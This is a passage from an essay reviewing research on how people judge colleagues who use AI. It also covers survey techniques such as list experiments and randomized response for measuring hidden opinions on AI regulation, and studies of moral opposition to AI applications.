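But that doesn't explain why some authors were penalised more than others for using AI. Reviewers took off 0.83 points when they thought the author was a woman and 0.41 when they thought the author was a man. Reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI tool took off 0.90 points on average, while adopters took off almost nothing. Men who had not adopted the tool took off 1.79 points when judging a woman who used AI (*d* = −0.89).

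Acar and colleagues say the penalty was also worse for older workers, but the experiment varied only the author's gender, and Çıtak's figures for age concern the penalty that engineers expected. The evidence on gender is mixed. Reif and colleagues found no difference between men and women, but Fortune (2026) describes a test in which reviewers saw identical AI-made CVs for "Emily Clarke" and "James Clarke" and were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted. The penalty may be larger for women mainly where colleagues already doubt their competence.

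A later experiment at Microsoft found no significant penalty. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four code snippets in October and November 2025. Each snippet was labelled to show whether its author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The AI label lowered competence ratings by a negligible amount (*d* = −0.07), statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same reviewers rated junior authors as less competent than senior ones for identical code, so the method could detect bias.

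The obvious difference is how common AI use was. At the company that Acar and colleagues studied, 41% of engineers had tried the AI tool after a year, while 98% of the Microsoft sample used AI to write code. Adopters in the earlier study also imposed almost no penalty, so the two results are consistent.

The Microsoft result has two weaknesses. The AI label was part of a short text message above the code, and nobody checked how many reviewers noticed it. The estimate is also imprecise. On the scale used above, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.27 to +0.13, which excludes the average penalty of 0.31 from the earlier study but not the 0.21 penalty that men received there.

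Butler and colleagues also describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann on trust in people who disclose that they used AI. The penalty for disclosure was smaller among evaluators who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. It was still present in American offices in the spring of 2026. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, reports an experiment in which 961 knowledge workers judged the same email. The company concludes that people who are honest about using AI still get labelled as lazy, and that saying the AI use served the team reduces this but doesn't eliminate it.

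### Does fear of judgement change what people do?

Other people's judgement matters for signalling only if people change their behaviour in response. Acar and colleagues surveyed 919 engineers, asking how far they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability if the manager knew they used AI. Among those who expected a minimal penalty, 61% had adopted the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But the average answer was below 2 on a 7-point scale for both men and women, so most engineers expected hardly any penalty. Some non-users may also have settled on fear of judgement as a respectable reason for a choice they had made on other grounds.

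*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives better evidence on causes because it compares visible with hidden AI use. Workers relied less on AI when a human resources manager could see how much they relied on it. When workers then evaluated others, they marked down heavy AI use, even though they had just experienced such judgement themselves. They could rank a worker who relied less on AI above one who was 10 percentage points more accurate.

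These workers could have been protecting their careers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a related experiment designed so that a good reputation brought no practical benefit, and participants still behaved as if relying on AI carried a stigma. People apparently dislike looking dependent on AI even when it has no practical consequences for them. This matters for polls because a respondent's career is almost never at stake. The same dislike also gives people a reason to under-report their AI use in surveys.

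### Paying to punish AI users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. In the first phase, British participants counted emojis in five crowded grids and earned a 20p bonus for each correct answer. Some had no access to a language model, while others could click a button to see a model's answer, which was always right. The researchers then told the people who could pay to punish a participant either how often that participant had really clicked the button or how often they claimed to have clicked it.

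In the second phase, 491 people from a sample representative of the UK each received 40p and could spend it on destroying the bonuses of people from the first phase, all of whom had earned the full £1. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, so destroying a whole bonus cost 20p. The people spending the money gained nothing from it. Each of them made 13 decisions, covering each level of AI use, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random.

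When targets had no access to a model, people destroyed about 10% of the bonus, which is the baseline for spite or carelessness. The table shows the average share they destroyed when targets had access.

| Grids solved with the model | Punisher sees actual use | Punisher sees claimed use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
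| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Someone who used the model for everything lost about 36p on average, which cost the punisher about 7p. The median loss was 20p, so a minority of harsh punishers pulled the average up. Punishment rose less steeply among people who often use language models, while general enthusiasm for technology made no difference.

Niszczota and Grützner think the punishers were enforcing a rule that reward should follow effort, and that they objected more to the user's character than to the AI. This fits their data, in which heavier AI users seemed lazier and people who seemed lazier lost more money. Punishing was costly and apparently only the researchers saw it, so it is better evidence of sincere disapproval than a rating is.

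However, the task favours that result. Counting emojis has no purpose except to make people exert effort, so someone who lets a model do it has skipped the only thing the bonus rewarded. Punishment might be much lower for someone who used AI to write a useful report. Each punisher also saw all six levels of AI use in a row, which may have suggested that the researchers wanted six different answers.

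Niszczota and Grützner also describe a double bind, in which AI users face punishment and people who say they didn't use AI face suspicion. The effect of suspicion was small. People who claimed no use lost 1.8 points more than people who visibly didn't use the model, and not significantly more than people who never had access. Heavy users lost about three times as much.

### Are professionals guarding their status?

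Sarkar offers a different explanation, based on class. Knowledge work pays well partly because entering it takes years of education and a command of the right kind of prose. AI lets people without that background produce competent work. Professionals feel that this threatens their identity, whose value depends on keeping others out. By shaming AI users, they mark the newcomers' work as not really work. Sarkar compares this to the old laws that stopped commoners from wearing velvet.

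Sarkar accepts that the usual objections to AI, such as its errors or its effect on jobs, may be correct, and that people who shame AI users may not know their own motive. Sarkar has felt this pressure too, and now avoids the word "delve" because readers associate it with ChatGPT.

Most of the evidence in the essay is quotations from critics of AI, which show that people shame AI users but not why. The experiments allow a better test of the motive. If shaming protects a profession, its members should shame AI users more than outsiders do.

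People outside a profession also penalize its members for using AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The participants were potential patients with no medical career to defend, and the people who punished the emoji counters weren't defending a profession either.

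In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, observers saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic and lazier, even when those people finished the message themselves and were open about using AI. Using AI for code or schedules attracted far less criticism. This conflicts with the class theory, which also predicts the harshest judgements for professional work. Nobody needs a professional qualification to write to a friend, so the observers must have been objecting to something else, probably a lack of care.

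Shame also occurs in cases the theory doesn't predict. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of computing students, one student recalls that the whole class would shame a teacher who used AI to come up with ideas. In this case, people still trying to enter a profession were shaming someone already established. Many students were also frustrated with themselves for using AI when the course allowed it.

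Some findings support Sarkar. Gai said in HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that the penalty at the Chinese company came mostly from senior male engineers who had not adopted the tool. Those men had status to lose, and they were hardest on women, whose standing was weaker. Ignorance of the tool could explain why non-adopters were harsh, but not why they were harsher to women.

The theory explains the Microsoft engineers less well. Sarkar cites research that puts technologists among the workers most exposed to AI, which should give them a strong motive to shame people who use it, yet the engineers did not penalize AI use. A defender could reply that refusing AI no longer distinguishes insiders from outsiders once every insider uses it.

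None of these experiments varied the user's class background. Researchers could test the effect of class directly by describing some AI users as graduates of famous universities and others as self-taught, then checking whether professionals penalise the self-taught users more than other people do. For now, beliefs about effort and care explain more of the results than class does, although status probably adds to the penalty in some workplaces.

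### Where avoiding AI counts against people

In principle, using AI could make someone look adaptable, and avoiding it could make them look backward. The clearest example is the hiring task, where managers who used AI often preferred candidates who did too. Their preference could come from experience of what AI can do, or from a tendency to favour people like themselves.

People also face pressure over what they say about AI, not just whether they use it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lecturer reported keeping quiet about a failed AI experiment because some colleagues "are in love with AI and won't hear anything bad against it." This is one person's account, but it shows how an enthusiastic workplace could make people sound more positive about AI than they are.

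The Microsoft experiment found no measurable penalty for not using AI, even though nearly everyone at Microsoft uses it. Reviewers responded the same way whether the label said the author had used AI or had not, and the confidence interval allows for only a small advantage to AI users. At the company that Acar and colleagues studied, a year of official promotion had not even removed the penalty for using AI. Managers who encourage a tool evidently don't make colleagues look down on those who avoid it, or at least not quickly.

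### Does the penalty reach opinions?

No published experiment seems to have tested how observers judge a person for fearing AI, praising it, or supporting or opposing its regulation. A few studies come close. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found them willing to vote against candidates because of their position on AI. But the survey measured stated intentions, and a voter can reject a candidate's policy without thinking less of the candidate as a person. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared pairs of proposed rules rather than judging the people who support them. The rules differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, and in whether government or technology firms were in charge.

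The social penalty for using AI may not extend to opinions about AI, because the penalty depends largely on effort. A person who says that AI needs no regulation hasn't avoided any work or earned an undeserved bonus by saying so.

The penalty for using AI could extend to people who praise it, if observers guess that they use it. Suppose that praising AI raises an observer's estimate that the speaker uses it at work from 50% to 80%. If knowing that someone uses AI lowers their perceived competence by 0.31 standard deviations, as in Acar and colleagues' experiment, then praising AI would lower it by 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.09 standard deviations. This effect is very small, and it would disappear among observers who use AI themselves.

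Expressing an opinion on AI risk could also hurt someone's reputation. Someone who warns of human extinction might seem conscientious or gullible, and someone who dismisses the warning might seem level-headed or callous. Experiments on AI use can't show which impression is more common in either case.

To find out, researchers could describe a colleague who gives her opinion of AI over lunch. They would randomly vary how worried she is, in five steps from "the fears are nonsense" to "it could kill us all", and separately vary whether she wants regulation and whether she uses AI. Observers would rate her competence and warmth, then decide whether to partner with her on a paid task. Other observers would read about a colleague with equally strong views on another topic, such as road safety, to check whether people dislike worriers in general.

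Five levels of worry are better than two because they can show whether approval keeps rising as she expresses more, which would reward exaggeration, or peaks at a moderate level, which would reward conformity.

People also like those who agree with them, so the researchers should record observers' own views some weeks before the experiment. They would also need to report results separately for groups such as engineers or supporters of one party, because a speaker cares what her own audience thinks. The samples would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 165 people in each if the effect is 0.31 standard deviations, but nearly 2,000 in each if it is 0.09.

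People signal in response to the approval they expect, which may differ from what they would get. A companion experiment should therefore ask speakers how they think others would judge each opinion, as Reif and colleagues did with AI users.

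## Survey methods that hide the individual answer

Observers may judge people for their opinions on AI without anyone changing a survey answer to please them. Survey researchers have spent decades developing ways to check for such changes, mostly on subjects like drug use, bribery and racial prejudice. They have recently used these methods to study AI use, but apparently not yet to study concern about AI or support for regulating it.

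### When people have a reason to misreport

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a person misreports a sensitive answer only if four conditions hold. She has somebody in mind who might judge her, possibly herself. She thinks this person could learn or guess her answer, and she thinks she knows which answer this person prefers. She also expects some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or a beating, if she gives a different one.

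National polls on AI regulation meet these conditions only weakly. A telephone interviewer hears the answer, but most respondents can't tell which answer the interviewer would prefer, and they will never speak to the interviewer again. In an anonymous web survey, nobody hears the answer, so the only remaining pressures are the respondent's wish to think well of herself and perhaps the presence of a spouse. A staff survey at an AI company would meet the conditions more strongly, because employees might suspect that a manager could trace their answers, and they would have a good idea of which answers the manager wanted.

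### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average, so any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

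In an invented example, a pollster shows 1,000 people four statements, about homework, Sunday shopping, city parking and changing the clocks, and they agree with 2.10 of them on average. Another 1,000 people see the same four plus "The government should regulate AI more", and they agree with 2.62 on average. The difference of 0.52 implies that 52% of people agree with the statement about AI. The pollster also asks a third group of 1,000 directly whether they agree with that statement, and 64% say they do. The extra 12 percentage points are the estimate of social desirability bias.

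The estimate depends on two assumptions. People must answer the harmless statements the same way whether or not the AI statement is on the list, and they must count the AI statement if and only if they agree with it.

The first assumption would fail if a serious statement about AI made city parking seem too trivial to have a view on. People given the longer list would then agree with fewer harmless statements, and the pollster would underestimate support for regulation. This seems rare. Blair and colleagues had enough data to test 166 list experiments for it, and 160 passed.

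The second assumption can fail because some counts reveal the answer. Someone who agrees with none of the five statements has to report zero, which shows that she doesn't want more regulation. If she finds that embarrassing, she may report one instead. In an office full of AI enthusiasts, the embarrassing view is wanting regulation, so someone who agrees with all five statements may report four. Researchers can reduce both problems by including one harmless statement that almost everyone accepts and one that almost everyone rejects.

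Careless respondents can make answers look biased even if they hide nothing. Suppose they pick a number at random, from 0 to 4 on the short list and from 0 to 5 on the long one. Their averages would be 2 and 2.5, and the difference of 0.5 would be read as 50% support for regulating AI. If true support were 64% and a fifth of respondents were careless, the list estimate would be 61%, and the pollster would report three points of bias that didn't exist.

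A list experiment also doesn't hide the answer from the person giving it, so it doesn't correct for answers people give to protect their self-image. A partisan who wants the poll to favour his side can add one to his count as easily as he can tick a box on a direct question.

### The price in sample size

In the invented example, suppose the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is then √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 4.5 points. With the smaller error in the direct question included, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point bias runs from about 3 to 21 points. Treating the direct figure as exact, the pollster would need 2 × (2.8/0.05)², or roughly 6,300, people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias.

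Blair and colleagues make the same comparison using typical values from past studies. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 points for a list experiment, so the list experiment has about 14 times the variance. A pollster would need 28,000 respondents to make the list experiment as precise as the direct question is with 2,000.

Because of this noise, a direct question is often the better choice even if it is slightly biased. With 1,000 respondents, it will usually be more accurate unless its bias is more than 5.5 points. Of the 264 list experiments in the review, 98 were probably so small that a direct question would have been better.

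Comparing groups is even harder. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups' true views only if it is more than 20 points. This is a serious limitation for studying opinions on AI, because if some groups exaggerate their worry and others hide it, the two can cancel out in a national figure and show up only when researchers look at groups separately.

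Researchers can reduce the noise by including pairs of harmless statements that few people would accept together, such as keeping the clocks on summer time or on winter time all year, so that the counts vary less. They can also give everyone two lists and add the sensitive statement to one of them at random, which halves the variance of the estimate.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this double design in July 2026 to study whether people who take paid online surveys had ever used an AI tool to help complete one. They gave the lists to 1,996 people and asked 504 others directly. Based on the variances in Blair and colleagues' review, a study of that size could reliably detect a bias of about 10 points, but not 5.

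### Cheating with ChatGPT

The best-known list experiment on AI is about cheating. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The control group counted how many of four harmless statements applied to them, such as having served on the class management board. A second group's list also included having cheated with ChatGPT, and a third group's included intending to do so. The control group then answered direct questions about both cheating and intending to cheat.

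| Statement | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14 (7) |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | −1 (7) |

The estimated share of past cheaters was almost three times as high with the list as with the direct question. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from almost 0 to about 28 percentage points, so the students may have hidden very little cheating or a great deal. The estimates for subgroups are even less reliable, and Nguyen and Goto's figures imply an impossible cheating rate of about −10% among newly enrolled women.

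Students might hide past cheating but freely admit plans to cheat because the university can punish only what they have already done. It fails first offenders in the subject and can expel repeat offenders. If fear of punishment caused the gap, we can infer little from it about opinions on AI regulation, since people aren't expelled for holding them.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation. About a third of respondents would have had to pick numbers at random to raise the figure from 9.6% to 23.7%. That much carelessness should also have raised the figure for intended cheating to about 32%, and it didn't.

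Nguyen and Goto had no record of who had really cheated, so they couldn't check which figure was more accurate. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) know of only two studies that made such a check by comparing list experiments with individual records. In both, the list was less accurate than the direct question. In the study of tax evasion by Ugandan firms, the list had a false positive rate of about 18%, against 5% for direct questions, apparently because people misunderstood the task. In the study of voting, many people seem to have given a plausible number without working through the list. A higher figure from a list experiment is therefore not always more accurate.

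### Randomized response

Researchers can also use chance to hide an answer. In randomized response, each person privately flips a coin, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and gives a fixed answer if it lands tails. If people are embarrassed to oppose AI regulation, the fixed answer to "Do you want AI regulated?" should be "no", so that nobody can tell whether someone who says "no" opposes regulation or flipped tails.

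If a share *p* of the public wants more regulation, the share who say "yes" will be *p*/2, because only half of the supporters answer truthfully. A pollster who hears "yes" from 26% of respondents would therefore estimate that 52% want more regulation. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 2.8 points, smaller than the 4.5 points for a list experiment with 2,000 respondents.

The method requires half of those who want AI regulated to say that they don't, an instruction many will dislike. If a tenth of that half say "yes" anyway, the share of "yes" answers rises to 28.6%, and the estimate of support rises from 52% to 57%.

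In a variant called the crosswise method, no respondent has to give a false answer. The respondent considers two statements, such as "I want AI regulated more" and "My mother was born between January and March", and reports only whether her answers to them are the same or different. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so if 52% of people want more regulation, 0.52 × 0.25 + 0.48 × 0.75, or 49%, should say "the same". The pollster works backwards from that share to estimate support for regulation. Careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%, much as they can in a list experiment.

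A meta-analysis that Bursztyn and colleagues cite found that estimates of stigmatised behaviour average 11 points higher under randomized response than under direct questioning. But where researchers could check the estimates against individual records, many were far from the truth, and some were negative.

Part of the problem is that many participants don't trust the method. Bursztyn and colleagues describe experiments by Coutts and Jann in which fewer than 23% of participants believed that it fully protected their anonymity, although more than 79% said they had completely understood the instructions. Other research suggests that such elaborate protection makes a question seem more sensitive. This could be a particular problem for AI regulation, which most people discuss without embarrassment, because having to flip a coin before answering might make them wonder whether something is wrong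 with their view.

### Asking about other people

In indirect questioning, a simpler method, the researcher asks people about themselves and then about their peers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas explains that people who feel bad admitting something don't feel bad saying their friends do it. The answers about friends may be closer to the truth if they come partly from what people know about themselves.

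Imas, Yier Ling and Alex Kale asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, while 90% said they believed the average student did. According to the Chicago Booth Review interview, students most often reported using it zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

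The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* argues that the two percentages should estimate the same thing, since the students are each other's peers. The researchers attribute the 30-point gap to shame. They showed the results to 98 undergraduates in a second survey and asked what could have caused the gap. Many pointed to shame and to the fear of seeming incompetent or lazy.

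However, the two percentages may not measure the same thing. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student is a user, so among honest, well-informed students, 60% would say they use AI and 100% would say the average student does. This objection applies if the question was about the average student, as The Hechinger Report describes it. It doesn't apply to the number of days, which is better evidence that at least one set of answers is inaccurate.

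The researchers also raise the possibility that students are wrong about their peers rather than dishonest about themselves. Students see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops and hear classmates talk about it, but they rarely notice someone not using it. The Hechinger Report notes that students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink. The second survey can't show which explanation is right, because its respondents were guessing at other people's motives, and one of them thought a small group of heavy users had misled everyone else.

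Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on screens when he walks to the back of his classroom. But the same kind of evidence could have misled the students, and he acknowledges that only data from their computers would settle the question. He also accepts that the bias could reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, where people might overstate their use.

Two measures of AI use can also differ widely without anyone hiding anything. In American surveys, 35% to 40% of workers say they use AI on the job, while the main survey of firms put adoption at 5% to 7%. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, attribute this gap largely to survey design.

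Indirect questioning is even harder to use for opinions on regulation. A student can see her friends' screens, but she may never have heard what they think of AI laws. If a pollster asks how many Americans want AI regulated, most people will probably answer from the news or guess.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a design in which researchers ask one random group how many people *would say* they agree with a policy, and another how many *would truly agree*. Both groups may misjudge the public, but if they do so in the same way, comparing their answers cancels out the errors. The difference then measures how much insincerity people expect from each other. When members of the same team used this design on other topics, the two sets of answers were similar, so they concluded that social desirability bias mattered little there. The design would suit AI regulation well, although people can be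 wrong about how sincere others are.

A survey of 214 university teachers who use generative AI asked about fairly concrete matters, such as their skill with AI and their willingness to share their prompts, instead of direct questions like "Is AI necessary?" *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) explains that such direct questions invite "cautious signalling", especially where a university's policy is unsettled. Since no comparison group answered the direct questions, the survey can't show how much signalling it avoided.

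### Private and public answers

A more direct test is to randomly assign some people to answer in private and others to answer where somebody can see or hear them, then compare the two groups. If 64% of those with an audience say they want AI regulated, compared with 59% of those without one, the audience raised stated support by five percentage points.

This test needs far fewer people than a list experiment because respondents answer the question directly instead of including their answer in a count. About 1,500 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference, compared with 6,300 for the list experiment. Blair and colleagues mention several ways to give respondents privacy in a face-to-face interview, such as a secret ballot, a physical barrier, or recorded questions played through headphones.

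Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, in which Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web, so having an interviewer added only 1.4 points, even though many people regard voting as a civic duty.

For the comparison to be fair, the groups must differ only in who can see the answer. If shy people refuse to take part when told that others will hear their answers, the public group will contain bolder people, and the pollster may mistake their boldness for the effect of an audience. The private group must also believe the promise of privacy. An overly insistent promise can make people suspicious, and a weak one may have no effect. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, hiding participants' identities from the experimenter had no significant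 effect on their behavior in games with money.

The choice of audience also matters. An engineer might sound more relaxed about AI in front of colleagues and more worried in front of his children's teachers. An experiment with a single audience could find a large effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on who was watching.

A difference between public and private answers doesn't mean that ordinary polls are biased by the same amount, because a web poll is already close to private. If people express five points more support in front of their neighbours than in private, that difference reflects how neighbours talk to each other, and the web poll's figure may still be nearly right.

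### How large a bias to expect

There are no direct measurements for AI risk or regulation, so the best guide is how people answer questions on other sensitive subjects. Blair and colleagues gathered 30 years of list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions. The table shows the average bias for some of the subjects they covered. A positive number means people claimed the behaviour or attitude more often when asked directly than in a list experiment.

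| Subject | Bias the researchers expected | Average bias in points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
| Voting | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overreporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
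| All subjects | Underreporting | −4 (−5 to −2) | 196 |
| All subjects | Overreporting | +12 (+8 to +15) | 68 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically under 10 points, and they were surprised to find almost none for prejudice. But exaggerating support for AI regulation would be overreporting, for which the average bias is 12 points (last row). That average is probably too high for a poll about AI in a democracy, because nearly a third of the overreporting studies asked about support for an authoritarian regime, where an unwelcome answer could lead to prison.

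Opinions on same-sex marriage are a closer comparison because they also concern policy, and people face social pressure over them. Blair and colleagues cite a study by Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk that found no statistically significant bias on that question.

The *Atlas* contains much larger distortions. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax. But in Norway, survey answers about voting matched the official register 96% of the time over five decades. These figures come from records of what people did, and there is no such record of what they think about regulation. They also mostly concern things that people might get into trouble for or feel ashamed of.

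A national web poll on AI is probably biased by a few points, in either direction. Even a 10-point bias, which is possible but unlikely, wouldn't overturn the main results. If 10 points of AP-NORC's 64% were exaggeration, 54% would still think AI is developing too quickly. The figure would fall to 50% only if the bias reached 14 points, the average for people asked about an authoritarian government. The bias could be larger in a profession or workplace with strong norms about AI.

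### What is missing for AI risk and regulation

The studies above that compared direct answers with hidden or indirect ones all measured AI use. No published list experiment or randomized response survey seems to have measured worry about AI risk or support for AI regulation. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments, but its respondents are language models.

Suitable questions already exist. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. A researcher would only have to turn this question into a statement that people accept or reject and add it to a list.

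Comparing answers given to interviewers with answers given on web forms might be easier still. Pew Research Center's *AI and its impact questionnaire* (2025) has parallel wording for online and telephone respondents. If anyone has compared the two groups' answers about AI, the result isn't widely known. A simple comparison could mislead, because telephone respondents may be older or use the internet less, and may worry more or less about AI for those reasons. To avoid this problem, Pew would need to find people willing to answer either way and randomly choose which of them to call.

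## Moral opposition to AI: conviction or display

Surveys that conceal individual answers can show whether people misreport a view, but not why they hold it. Some people may object to AI on principle, so no evidence that it is safe or useful would persuade them. Psychologists call it moralization when a preference becomes a matter of right and wrong. A moralized objection could be a deep conviction, but voicing one is also a good way to look principled.

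The main research on whether moral opposition to AI is conviction or display is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. Its latest version reports four studies about particular uses of AI, such as making art or giving legal advice, rather than AI risk in general or AI regulation.

### How many people object on moral grounds

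The first study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* looked for moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies known for attracting moral opposition. The paper also reports surges in moral language about AI after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But editors write headlines to attract attention, so a moral headline is weak evidence of how its readers feel. The headlines are also the paper's only evidence of change over time. Its surveys show that some people hold moralized views of AI, but not that those views began as mere preferences.

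The surveys asked representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI. Depending on the application, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They said that they would still object if the feared harms were absent (consequence insensitivity), that a little is as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and that it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom (universalism).

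People who oppose AI regardless of its consequences are a minority. If 60% of opponents were insensitive to consequences, they would make up about 4% of the public for the least opposed application and 26% for the most opposed. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth application it studied. Another version states that most participants do not oppose using AI. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, also stresses that the moralizers are a minority, even if they are loud.

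### Why a refusal to budge is ambiguous

Asking people whether any benefit could make AI art acceptable doesn't reveal whether their opposition is conviction or display. Two illustrators might both answer no. One believes that art has to come from a person. The other has no strong view but wants fellow illustrators to think him loyal, and "it depends on the benefits" would sound weak.

Suppose 100 people oppose AI art. Forty worry about its effects, 40 sincerely hold a rule against it, and 20 want to look principled. When asked whether anything would change their minds, 10% of the worriers and 90% of each of the other two groups say no. That makes 4 + 36 + 18, or 58 people, so a researcher could correctly report that most opponents answer as if they held a rule. The question filters out most of the worriers, but it doesn't help separate the sincere rule-holders from the people who want to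 look principled. The ratio of the first group to the second is two to one among all opponents, and it is the same among those who say nothing would change their minds.

Asking people to suppose that AI legal advice is safe and beneficial may also fail to filter out everyone who is worried about consequences. A woman who distrusts the companies that sell the advice may ignore the supposition and answer about the advice she expects. Or she may accept it but still worry about something it doesn't mention, such as what will happen to young lawyers who need simple cases to learn from. In either case she would look insensitive to consequences, even though they are all she cares about.

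A fixed moral rule isn't necessarily irrational. Many people would oppose torture even if it reliably produced useful information, and few would call them unreasonable. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI. The objector's motives don't settle that question.

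AI enthusiasts can be just as unwilling to change their minds. Researchers could likewise ask people who want AI to advance faster whether they would still want this if it destroyed more jobs than it created. Someone who says yes might sincerely believe humanity has a duty to pursue progress, or might want to look bold.

### One factor and five qualities

In the moralization surveys, a single factor, or underlying score for each person, best explained attitudes to the different AI applications. Someone who objects to AI art more than most people do also tends to object more to AI lawyers. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that people have a general moral feeling about AI and don't weigh the risks and benefits of each application separately. The early version makes the stronger claim that the moral attitude comes first and shapes later rationalizations.

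The factor can't establish that order, because people reported all these attitudes in the same survey. It also doesn't have to be moral in origin. A settled distrust of technology companies or a steady wish to look principled would push a person's answers in the same direction for every application.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They recruited 600 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and kept 589 after excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. Each participant judged 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. For each one, they ticked any of five qualities that applied (it is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

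Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. The researchers predicted each average from the share of people who ticked each quality, using a formula fitted to the other 99 items. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings.

One item shows how such a formula works. For a company that deliberately trains an AI on false data to make it biased, 57% ticked risky, 45% beneficial, 95% dishonest, 34% unnatural and 40% less accountable. Eriksson and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the 20 items about how people treat AI systems, and it gives

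6.44 − 2.01(0.57) + 0.26(0.45) − 2.73(0.95) − 2.74(0.34) − 0.81(0.40) ≈ 1.6

The actual average was 1.5. The formula is less accurate for shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. It gives 4.3, but people rated this 5.2.

The same people ticked the qualities and then judged acceptability minutes later, so they may have ticked "risky" because they already disliked an application. To check, Eriksson and colleagues calculated ratings separately for people who found an application acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two so that neither side's attitude could dominate. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial but about half the headline figure. The two groups largely agreed about which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). So people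 who cite benefits to defend a view of AI may well have formed the view first, whether they support AI or oppose it.

The single factor and the five qualities are compatible because the factor explains differences between people, while the qualities explain differences between applications. Suppose Ana rates three applications 6, 4 and 2, while Ben rates them 5, 3 and 1. Ben's stronger general dislike of AI accounts for the one-point gap between them on every application, but not for why both prefer the first application to the third. The five qualities explain that shared preference.

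Ben also rates applications differently, which somebody who only wants to show that he is against AI has little reason to do. In the real data, differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of all the variation in individual ratings, so most people were paying attention to what the AI would do. This doesn't rule out display altogether, since a person can tick "dishonest" because it seems the right answer to give.

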